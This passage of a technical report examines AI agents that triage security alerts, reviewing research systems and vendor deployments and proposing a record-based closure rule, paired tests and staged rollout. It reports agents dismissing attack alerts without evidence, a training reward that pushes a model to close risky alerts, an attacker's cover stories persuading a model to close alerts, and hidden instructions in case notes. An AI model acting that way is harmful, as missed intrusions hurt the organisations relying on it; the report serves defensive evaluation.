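The clearest pattern concerned empty searches. ReAct dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned a record, but 98.6% when none did. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when no search returned a record. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, and none of the designs checked whether the agent had searched enough.

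Dismissing alerts without retrieving any records is a hard habit to notice because it usually works. Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations ended this way, and 937 of those dismissals (82%) were correct, in a benchmark where attacks cause almost one alert in five. If attacks caused only one alert in 200, almost all such dismissals would look correct. Under the closure rule, an agent that searches for a ticket and finds none can't close the alert, because it has no record number to put in its proposal.

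Asking the agent to reconsider its verdicts made them less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, dismissing many attacks that the agent had already caught. In 74 of the 95 verdicts that changed under Self-Refine, the agent had retrieved nothing new and only reinterpreted what it had. A SOC that asks its agent "Are you sure this was approved?" should expect similar results, which is another reason to have a program fetch the ticket instead.

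The agents also took no more care before dismissing an alert, which ends the investigation, than before escalating it. They made about the same number of searches in both cases, and in four of the five designs, they had found fewer records when they dismissed.

### AIDA: stronger evidence for dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, which divides the work among four roles:

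- The Strategist chooses the searches and commits to a verdict, citing the evidence for it.
- The Executor, which is ordinary code, runs the searches. It notes in a ledger whether each one found records, found nothing or failed, and no role can overwrite an entry.
- The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence without the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
- The Judge decides, or orders another round of searches. There are at most three rounds.

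The Judge's instructions require concrete evidence of malicious activity before it escalates an alert. It can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was benign, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 from the attack, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and few of the alerts it sent were false alarms, since 18.0% of all alerts came from the attack. It made more than twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. In a second scenario, with different attacks and 337 alerts, it caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts.

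It is less clear which part of AIDA reduced the number of missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times in the main test, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. This saved analysts some work but didn't catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist and Executor alone caught 50, the same number as all four roles together, while processing less than a fifth of the text. The reduction therefore seems to come from how these two roles gather evidence, which includes recording an empty search as a gap to fill. A SOC on a tight budget could start with these two roles and add the others later.

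The results provide little evidence about dual-use activity. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from an outsider guessing the addresses of web pages and 94 from an outsider probing a WordPress site for weaknesses. Few administrators do work that resembles either. Only two alerts involved someone gaining administrator rights through sudo, which Keller could plausibly do, and AIDA missed one of them. The researchers acknowledge that two cases are too few to support a conclusion.

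The evidence was also telemetry, meaning recorded activity such as logins, network traffic and other alerts. It included no approvals, so the Judge could find only that an action looked ordinary. In one example from the study, the Judge dismissed an alert about seven mail logins within three minutes because they all came from one internal address, none had failed and nothing linked the account to an attack. The alert was harmless, but an intruder who used Keller's password from her own workstation would leave much the same evidence, and a more complete search of the logs would only confirm the same facts.

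Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the Executor access to change records and approved maintenance. That would supply the missing context, but the Judge would not have to use it. If the closure rule ran after the Judge, an alert with no matching record would stay open even if the Judge found the investigation complete.

Such a rule would also make the result depend less on the model. AIDA enforces the order of its steps in code, but gives its standards of evidence to the model as instructions. It performed as well with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught fewer than one in ten attack alerts.

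### Canale's pipeline: limiting what the model may close

Canale tested limits that a program does enforce, although they concern risk instead of authorization. In the triage experiment described earlier, Gemini 4 could close any alert and removed 31% of the detected attacks from the analysts' queue. Canale's complete pipeline instead sends some alerts straight to analysts: rare, severe signals, such as code loading into the core of the operating system, and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 judges the rest, and can close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

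Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts would have seen 102 of them regardless of the model's verdict, so only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25, and it cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The model was less reliable than this suggests. It closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack. Every attack still had at least one open alert, because the detection software raises alerts about every person, device and service that an attack touches. Cover stories failed for the same reason. An attacker with four rounds of feedback persuaded Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert in two of seven attacks, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

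The better detection software contributed more to the improvement than the policy did. In one of the simulated periods, analysts saw 67% of the attacks with it and 37% with the simpler software, with the same model and the same number of false positives. The limits on risk and confidence also helped, since Gemini 4 would have lost four attacks without them.

Canale then generated three fresh periods without changing the pipeline. False positives stayed at 5.8 a day, but Gemini 4 erased 4 of the 128 attacks that the software had detected. As Canale says, the earlier zero was partly luck. Gemini 4 also doesn't always give the same answer. It left one attack's only alert open in the original run, then closed it on a second scoring.

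The pipeline also detected few attacks of kinds that Canale hadn't used to tune its rules. In the first three periods, it found 113 of 128 familiar attacks but only 14 of 81 unfamiliar ones, and a stricter rule for closing alerts can't help with attacks that never raise one.

In Keller's session, Canale's policy would leave a gap for low-risk alerts. If the snapshot raised a single alert with a risk score of 0.7, and Gemini 4 was confident that the snapshot was a backup, the policy would let the model close the alert without any authorization record. A SOC can keep Canale's limits, which get the most dangerous alerts to analysts quickly, and apply the closure rule to any alert the model would then close.

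### A training reward that favors closing

A company with a history of labelled alerts may want to train its own model. Canale did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It first learned from correct answers, then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores for each verdict were:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is benign |
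|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

This looks cautious. The model loses a point for closing an attack and gains half a point for sending one to review. But suppose an alert has probability p of being an attack. The average scores are then:

closing = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 2p

review = p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.5p

Closing pays more than review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which simplifies to p < 0.4. Calling the alert malicious earns 1.5p − 0.5 on average, which is also less than closing for any p below 0.4. A model that wanted the highest score would therefore close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack. (The calculation leaves out smaller rewards for citing the right events.)

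Canale tested the trained models on attack types absent from their training. After one pass through the correct answers, the model closed 36% of the alerts about these attacks. Reinforcement learning made this worse in all six runs, raising the share to between 43% and 86%. It also raised the share of alerts closed for familiar attacks from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second pass through the correct answers, without reinforcement learning, lowered the shares to 13% for unfamiliar attacks and 2% for familiar ones.

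The scores may not be the whole explanation. If they were, a larger penalty for closing an attack should make the agent close fewer of them. With a penalty of c points, closing an alert scores better on average when the probability of an attack, p, is below 1 / (1.5 + c), so raising c from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 40% to about 15%. Canale tried this twice. The share of attack alerts closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

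Part of the reason is the training method, which gives the model each alert eight times and rescales the scores within the eight answers. If the answers include only closures and reviews, there are just two different scores, and rescaling makes the gap between them the same whatever the penalty. The larger penalty therefore often had no effect. Canale presents the incentive as a hypothesis that fits the results, which seems fair.

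Even if a larger penalty worked as intended, it would have to be very large. In the illustration, about 1 in 61 alerts without a matching record is an attack, so the penalty for closing an attack would have to be about 60 points to make review the better choice. A simpler scheme would reward a closure only when the model cites a record that covers the action, and penalize any other closure even if the alert turns out to be harmless. The better choice would then no longer depend on the probability of an attack. Canale did not test this scheme.

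The model's mistakes are another reason to check records. Of the 83 alerts about unfamiliar attacks, 56 concerned break-glass access without an emergency. After reinforcement learning with the original penalty, the model still closed between 41 and 55 of them. Its context included whether the engineer was on call, but not the incident system's list of current emergencies. A program could have searched that list and kept all 56 alerts open.

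### Elastic's own security team

The most detailed first-hand accounts of such agents come from Elastic, whose security team runs the agents on tens of thousands of alerts a month. The team's first principle is to use a fixed database query wherever one can answer the question, because a query is cheaper than a language model, gives the same answer every time and is not affected by instructions hidden in the logs. For alerts from cloud services, up to 16 queries check whether the network address belongs to the company's known infrastructure. If any query returns a result, the alert is closed without being sent to a model.

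Elastic has put a closure rule in code, so an analyst can read exactly why an alert closed. But the rule tests whether activity is familiar. Elastic's example query looks for a low-risk login from the same address in the past 24 hours, and doesn't check whether the person in the alert made that login. An intruder working through an employee's office computer could satisfy it.

An agent receives the alerts that remain after the queries, along with information from more than 20 sources, such as the user's role, the machine's owner and recent cases involving the same address. It labels each alert "true positive" or "false positive" and rates its confidence as high or low. A false positive with high confidence closes automatically, usually within a minute of the alert, even if no approval for the activity exists. The agent can describe its assessment as "unknown", but it can't give a verdict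 of "unverified". Elastic says the whole process takes under 3 minutes, while an analyst used to take 30.

In a later account, Elastic reports that its agents' accuracy rose from 60% to 92% without a change of model. At 60%, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries because checking them took longer than investigating the alert. The team then gave the agents the instructions that engineers write for each detection rule, personnel data showing who had joined recently or was about to leave, and analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days. Analysts can now close a case and mark the agent as correct with one click.

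The 92% measures how often the agent's verdict agreed with the reason the analyst chose for closing the case. Analysts read the verdict before choosing, and agreeing takes one click, so agreement could rise because the agents improved or because people checked less. Elastic's explanation is plausible, since more context also helped Canale's models, but the figure can't show which of these caused the agreement.

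It also doesn't show which kind of error the agents made. Elastic mentions a rule that fires 50 times, with 48 of those alerts being false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" would score 96% on that rule and miss both real cases. Elastic does not report how many attacks the agents called harmless, which a reader would need to know to judge whether the agents are safe to rely on.

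### Whether past closures carry authorization

Elastic's agents rely heavily on those earlier closures. The instructions for the agent that looks for patterns in them say that an analyst's chosen reason "should be seen as the truth", and tell it to link any past case involving exactly the same activity. This makes sense for recurring noise, because analysts shouldn't have to rediscover every month that a backup product sets off a rule.

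A past closure shows that an analyst accepted an earlier alert. If Keller's September snapshot had a ticket, that ticket approved only the September snapshot, and somebody still has to approve October's. If the analyst closed the September alert because backups are part of Keller's job, the closure contains no approval. Although the case number makes it look like evidence, an agent that cites that closure in October is only repeating the analyst's judgment that the activity was plausible.

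One wrong verdict can lead to more wrong verdicts in this arrangement. Suppose an intruder takes a snapshot with Keller's account and an analyst wrongly accepts it as legitimate. When the intruder returns a week later, the agent finds a closed case with the same account, server and command, and proposes the same verdict. The analyst clicks the button to accept it, which creates a second precedent. Elastic gives analysts a field for marking a verdict as wrong, and the agents read those corrections. But someone has to notice the mistake before correcting it, and analysts rarely review closed alerts.

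Text in old cases can also mislead the agent. Elastic gave its pattern-finding agent no tools, partly so that instructions hidden in the data could not change its behavior. The agent can't run a query for an attacker, but it still reads comments and summaries. If somebody copied a cover story into a case, the agent would later read it as part of the case history.

A SOC can make past closures useful for authorization by adding fields to the analysts' form for the number and expiry date of the approval they relied on. If the September closure cites a standing approval for a monthly snapshot of DC-02, the agent can put that number in its October proposal, and the program can check whether the approval still applies and covers the new snapshot. If the approval number is missing, the agent can learn from the closure only that someone once found the activity acceptable.

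### Slack, ServiceNow and other deployments

Slack's agents, described earlier, include a Critic that reviews the experts' findings. In Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (April 2026), an investigation has no fixed number of rounds and continues until the Director, which asks the questions, ends it. According to a daily.dev summary of the same title, the Critic had rated 170,000 findings on a five-level credibility scale, and about 26% fell below "plausible".

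Such a review catches claims that the evidence doesn't support, but "Keller's account ran ntdsutil on DC-02" would get the highest rating whether or not anyone had approved the snapshot.

ServiceNow is well placed to check approvals because its software already holds many companies' tickets. Its documentation page *Security incident wrap up generator AI agent*, updated in August 2026, describes an agent that validates a security incident before closing it. But if the user asks to close the incident as a false positive, the agent skips validation and closes it immediately. A company requiring authorization would have to remove that exception, at least for dual-use activity.

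In Sacra's *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, an unnamed security chief describes agents that pick out false positives "based on historical data", with analysts confirming the result before anything happens. The interview also mentions companies building agents on top of Jira, which many IT departments use for tickets, and GitHub, which stores code reviews. A company with those connections can already reach two of the records that the closure rule needs. It would still have to move permission to close alerts from the agent to a program that reads those records.

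## Testing the agent before it is allowed to close alerts

Even if a program decides when alerts may close, they can still close for the wrong reason. The program may accept a ticket for the wrong server, or the agent may find so few of the valid tickets that almost no alerts close. A SOC can test for both faults before using the system on real alerts by giving the agent the same activity several times and changing only the authorization record.

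### The paired test

Take Keller's session on DC-02, with its snapshot and its copy to FS-07. The tester loads its logs into a test environment that has its own ticket system, because a false approval in the live one could cover a real intruder. The agent then investigates five versions:

| Version | What the agent can find | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | CHG-4101, which approves both actions for that night | Close |
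| No record | Nothing about DC-02 | Keep open |
| Another machine | CHG-4102, which approves the same work on DC-01 | Keep open |
| Expired record | CHG-4101, with a window that ended a day earlier | Keep open |
| Nonexistent ticket | No record, but the command line includes the number CHG-4199 | Keep open |

The logs are identical in all five versions except for the ticket number in the last one, so a restore test is an equally plausible explanation for the session in each. An agent that judges by plausibility will tend to give the same verdict every time, while one that checks authorization records will close only the first version. The right outcome depends only on the record, so the tester doesn't need to know whether the session was an attack, and a SOC can build the test from ordinary sessions in its own logs.

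*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to test investigation agents at Amazon Web Services. When an old case had turned out to be a false alarm, the researchers replayed a real attack in the same cloud environment. Their method changes the activity, whereas the paired test keeps the activity the same and changes the authorization record.

The results below are invented. Three agents each investigate all five versions of 40 sessions, and the table gives the number of sessions each agent closes.

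| Version | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| No record | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| Another machine | 37 | 21 | 0 |
| Expired record | 37 | 16 | 0 |
| Nonexistent ticket | 38 | 9 | 0 |

Agent A closes 38 sessions that have a valid authorization record and 36 that have none, so the record makes almost no difference to whether it closes a session. Its summaries may still cite ticket CHG-4101 whenever the ticket exists, and someone who read only those summaries would think the agent relied on it.

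Agent B looks for a ticket but doesn't check it properly. It rarely closes sessions with no record, but it closes more than half of those whose ticket is for another machine. An invented ticket number also raises its closures from 3 to 9.

Agent C closes nothing without a valid record. It also leaves six properly approved sessions open, and the tester should find out why. For example, the approved steps may be written in prose that the comparison couldn't match.

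An agent that never closed an alert would get 160 of the 200 answers right, compared with 148 for Agent B. A better score is the number of sessions for which an agent gets all five versions right, which is 34 for Agent C, at most 19 for Agent B and at most 2 for Agent A.

The tester should run each version more than once, because some models change their answers between identical runs. If Agent A changes its verdict on two sessions between such runs, the difference between 38 and 36 could be due to chance. Recording the agent's proposals separately from the program's decisions also helps. If the agent proposes closing 30 sessions that have no authorization record and the program blocks them all, no alert is wrongly closed, but a bug in the program could let all 30 through.

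Other versions of the test can have someone add the copy step after the approval, or have the ticket system return an error. The tester can also keep the valid record but remove every earlier use of ntdsutil from the account's history. In that last case the agent should still close the alert, and an agent that leaves it open is checking whether the work is typical rather than authorized.

### What to measure

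Overall accuracy is a poor measure when almost all alerts are benign. Begimher and colleagues tested their own agent on 475 attacks and 319 benign alerts. It dismissed 14 of the attacks and raised 85 false alarms, so 87.5% of its verdicts were right. The table applies the same error rates to the illustration with 10,000 alerts and 50 attacks, and compares the result with an agent that closes every alert unread.

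| Agent | Attacks closed | Benign alerts left open | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested agent's error rates | 1.5 | 2,651 | 73.5% |
| Closes every alert | 50 | 0 | 99.5% |

Accuracy ranks the useless agent far ahead. A SOC learns more from separate measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Wrongful closures per attack | Attack alerts closed, divided by all attack alerts |
| Attacks lost | Attacks with no alert left open, divided by all attacks that raised one |
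| Closures backed by a valid record | Closures for which a reviewer can find a covering approval, divided by all closures |
| Share unverified | Alerts that the program leaves unverified, divided by all alerts |
| Time to resolve | Time from the alert until the program or a person settles it |
| Analyst hours | Time spent on follow-up, questions to owners and reviews |

The rate of wrongful closures depends on whether it is calculated as a share of all alerts or of attacks. In the illustration, an agent that accepted plausible stories wrongly closed 0.4% of all alerts, but those were 80% of the attacks.

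The share of closures backed by a valid record is the easiest metric to track in live operation, because a SOC seldom learns which of its closed alerts were attacks. Under the closure rule, this share should be 100% for dual-use activity. Anything lower means that the program has a fault or that someone has found a way around it.

Time to resolve should include any wait for an owner's answer. Wei and colleagues report a median of 152 seconds per alert for their team of agents and 45 seconds for a single agent with tools. If the verdict after 152 seconds is "undetermined", someone still has to settle the alert. The SOC should also report the slowest tenth of cases, because the median can be short even when some alerts wait for days.

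Analyst hours should include the time of people outside the SOC. In the earlier calculation, owners' answers took almost half the total hours.

### How many attacks the test needs

An agent that closes none of the attacks in a test may still close some in real use. Suppose it wrongly closes a share p of all attacks, and the test contains n independent attacks, meaning that the result for one doesn't help to predict another. The probability that the agent closes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

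(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n

| Independent attacks in the test | Upper limit if the agent closes none | Upper limit if it closes one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

An agent that catches all 30 attacks in a test could still close nearly one attack in ten. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect scores for a triage agent on six alerts. The simpler method it was compared with found 75% of the attacks, which implies that only four of the six alerts were attacks. With only four attacks tested, the agent's true miss rate could be as high as 53%.

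By the same calculation, Canale's best result, in which Gemini 4 erased none of 25 attacks, allows a true rate of up to 11%.

Variations on one attack are not independent tests, because an agent that misunderstands the attack will probably fail most of them. Begimher and colleagues made their 794 cases from 129 incident patterns by having a language model change details such as resource names, regions and times. If the agent always passed or failed all the variations of a pattern together, a perfect score would count as no more than 129 cases and would be consistent with a miss rate of 2.3%. For the same reason, the five versions of Keller's session count as one case. Ten runs of the same case also count as one, though they measure how much the model's answers vary.

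If none of the 300 attacks has a record that resembles an approval, the test shows only that the program leaves alerts open when there is no such record. Most of the attacks should therefore involve an intruder whose activity nearly matches a real approval, such as one using a stolen account that has a genuine ticket for a neighbouring server.

A SOC that wants the 1% limit for each class of alert needs 300 attacks in each class. Ten classes with 30 attacks each would support a limit of about 1% for that mixture, but about 10% for any one class.

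### What public benchmarks leave out

Few SOCs can build 300 independent attacks on their own, so a public benchmark would help. None of the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks discussed here both gives the agent a searchable set of change tickets and makes the right verdict depend on them.

Some benchmarks don't test the decision to close an alert. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent 57 tables of logs from a fictional company and tests it with questions about eight simulated attacks. The answers are details such as a network address or an account name. The tables cover logins, devices, email, cloud services and network traffic, but not change tickets. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions about how malicious software behaves and about reports on attackers.

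*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a benchmark that contains 135 alerts, 55 of which concern attacks. The agent receives captured network traffic and decides whether the alert is a true or false positive. One example is an alert about a port scan, in which one machine probes another to see which services respond. A company's own approved vulnerability scanner can produce the same traffic, and the packets would not show who had approved it.

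Begimher and colleagues come closer to testing dual-use activity, because some of their harmless cases are legitimate administrative work that resembles an attack. But the agent's evidence comes from Amazon's activity log and the cloud resources, and the benchmark is designed so that an investigation reveals clear signs of benign intent. An agent that closes alerts on a well-supported explanation can therefore score well without looking for an approval.

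The benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues lets agents look up which machine an alert came from, but not who approved the activity. Three of its 225 attack alerts have log lines that differ from harmless ones only in time and process number, and AIDA missed all three. Wei and colleagues collected several thousand investigations from working SOCs, and the tools they describe retrieve user and machine records. One of their labels for harmless alerts is "suspicious but expected behavior", which records an analyst's expectation rather than an approval.

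*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) describes SOC-bench, a planned benchmark that reproduces one ransomware incident and excludes all red-team operations, which are the approved activity that looks most like an attack.

Canale's simulator has the most relevant material, because some of its attacks involve a missing or hasty approval. It also suits paired comparisons, since a tester can add something to the simulated company and leave every other event unchanged. However, it lacks a ticket system that the agent can search.

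Simulating authorization records looks feasible. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a product that generates a fictional company and imitates 74 business products, including ServiceNow, which agents query as they would the real ones. The benchmark sets business tasks and uses only ten of the products, but a similar simulator could supply tickets to match a set of attack logs. The simulator's builders would still have to write rules on who may approve what, then repeat each activity with valid, missing, mismatched and forged records.

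### Checks during live operation

A test environment has tidy logs and a ticket system that is always available, so some faults appear only in production. The SOC can look for these by commissioning red-team exercises without telling the agent. It has to keep the approval for each exercise out of every system that the agent or the program can read. Otherwise, the program might find the approval and correctly close the alert.

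In one exercise, testers might take a snapshot of a domain controller without any ticket. In another, they might do so while a ticket for a neighbouring server is open. In both cases, the alert should stay open until a person resolves it. A manager who knows about the exercise must be on call throughout, so that the SOC doesn't disconnect a domain controller because of a drill. If the agent wrongly closes no alerts in twelve exercises a year, its true rate of wrongful closures could still be 22%, so the exercises are more useful for finding broken connections than for estimating how often the agent fails.

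The SOC can also have analysts re-review a random sample of closed alerts. The reviewer should see the logs and records but not the agent's verdict or summary. The SOC should mix in some alerts that stayed open so the reviewer can't assume the agent closed them all. Reviewers also make mistakes. The security engineers who labelled cases for Begimher and colleagues agreed on the verdict 94.2% of the time, so a third person should settle any disagreement between the reviewer and the agent before the SOC counts it as the agent's error.

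Random review rarely finds a wrongful closure when the closure rule works. In the illustration, a sample of 300 closures has about a 2% chance of including an attack if the SOC requires records. If the SOC accepts plausible stories, the chance is about 72%, though the reviewer would still have to recognize the attack. The sample is more useful for checking whether closures have valid records. If all 300 do, fewer than 1% of all closures probably lack one. The SOC can also review additional closures that involved sensitive servers or relied on unusually broad tickets.

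Finally, the SOC needs alarms for when the data that the program depends on is missing or out of date. Old data is more dangerous than a complete outage, which only leaves alerts open. If the program reads a copy of the ticket system and cancellations stop arriving, it may close Wednesday's alert based on an approval that the head of infrastructure withdrew on Tuesday. A script can test for this every few minutes by creating, changing and cancelling a ticket for a fictitious server, and checking that each step reaches the program.

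Inventory failures affect the alerts themselves. When Canale removed the device inventory from the simulation, the detection software could no longer link people's devices to their accounts and raised 64% more false positives.

Missing logs can cause the program to close an alert wrongly even when every ticket is correct. If the event for the 02:31 copy never arrives, the program receives only the snapshot event, which CHG-4103 covers, and closes the alert. The program should wait until it has DC-02's logs up to the end of the session, and keep the alert open if there is a gap in them.

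### A staged rollout

The agent can start by giving advice while the program records which alerts it would have closed. The SOC then lets the program close one narrow class of alerts at a time. The figures in the table are examples.

| Stage | What the program may close | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing | The agent and program pass the paired test and wrongly close none of 300 independent attacks. Reviewers find a valid record for each of 300 closures the program would have made |
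| One narrow class | Recurring backups on ordinary servers, with an approval for the exact script, schedule and destination | Three months without an unsupported closure or a failed red-team exercise |
| More classes, one at a time | Work under tickets that list the person, machine, time and steps | The same conditions for each class |
| High-impact actions | Copies of the directory database, if the company decides to automate these at all | None |

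*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI companion for SOC analysts, argues that a human analyst must close each ticket and bear responsibility for the decision, even if the AI supplied wrong information. It also argues that analysts are likely to be reluctant to accept the output without checking it. That reluctance may fade after a few hundred correct suggestions in a row. The SOC can measure how often analysts independently agree with the agent by hiding its proposal in a random tenth of alerts until the analyst has recorded a verdict.

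The SOC should write down in advance what sends a class back to advice only:

- A reviewer finds a wrongful closure or a closure without a valid record. The SOC then also reopens earlier closures that relied on the same kind of record.
- The ticket, inventory or log feed fails its check. Closing can resume once the feed works and the program has rechecked the alerts it closed in the meantime.
- Closures rise sharply without a matching rise in approved work. Somebody may have opened a ticket that covers far too much.
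- Someone changes the model, its instructions, the ticket form or the rules on who may approve work. The class stays at advice only until the new version passes the paired test.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes fewer cases than testing one alone, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. Tsegai and colleagues compare agents this way, using McNemar's exact test. If the new version is right in nine disagreements and the old one in one, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If the split is three to one, the figure is 63%, so the SOC can't tell which version is better.

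A SOC shift leader who suspects that the agent has closed an alert about a real intruder should be able to stop automatic closing without asking the agent's developers. Stopping it by mistake uses a few hours of analysts' time, but during a delay the agent could close more alerts about the same intruder.
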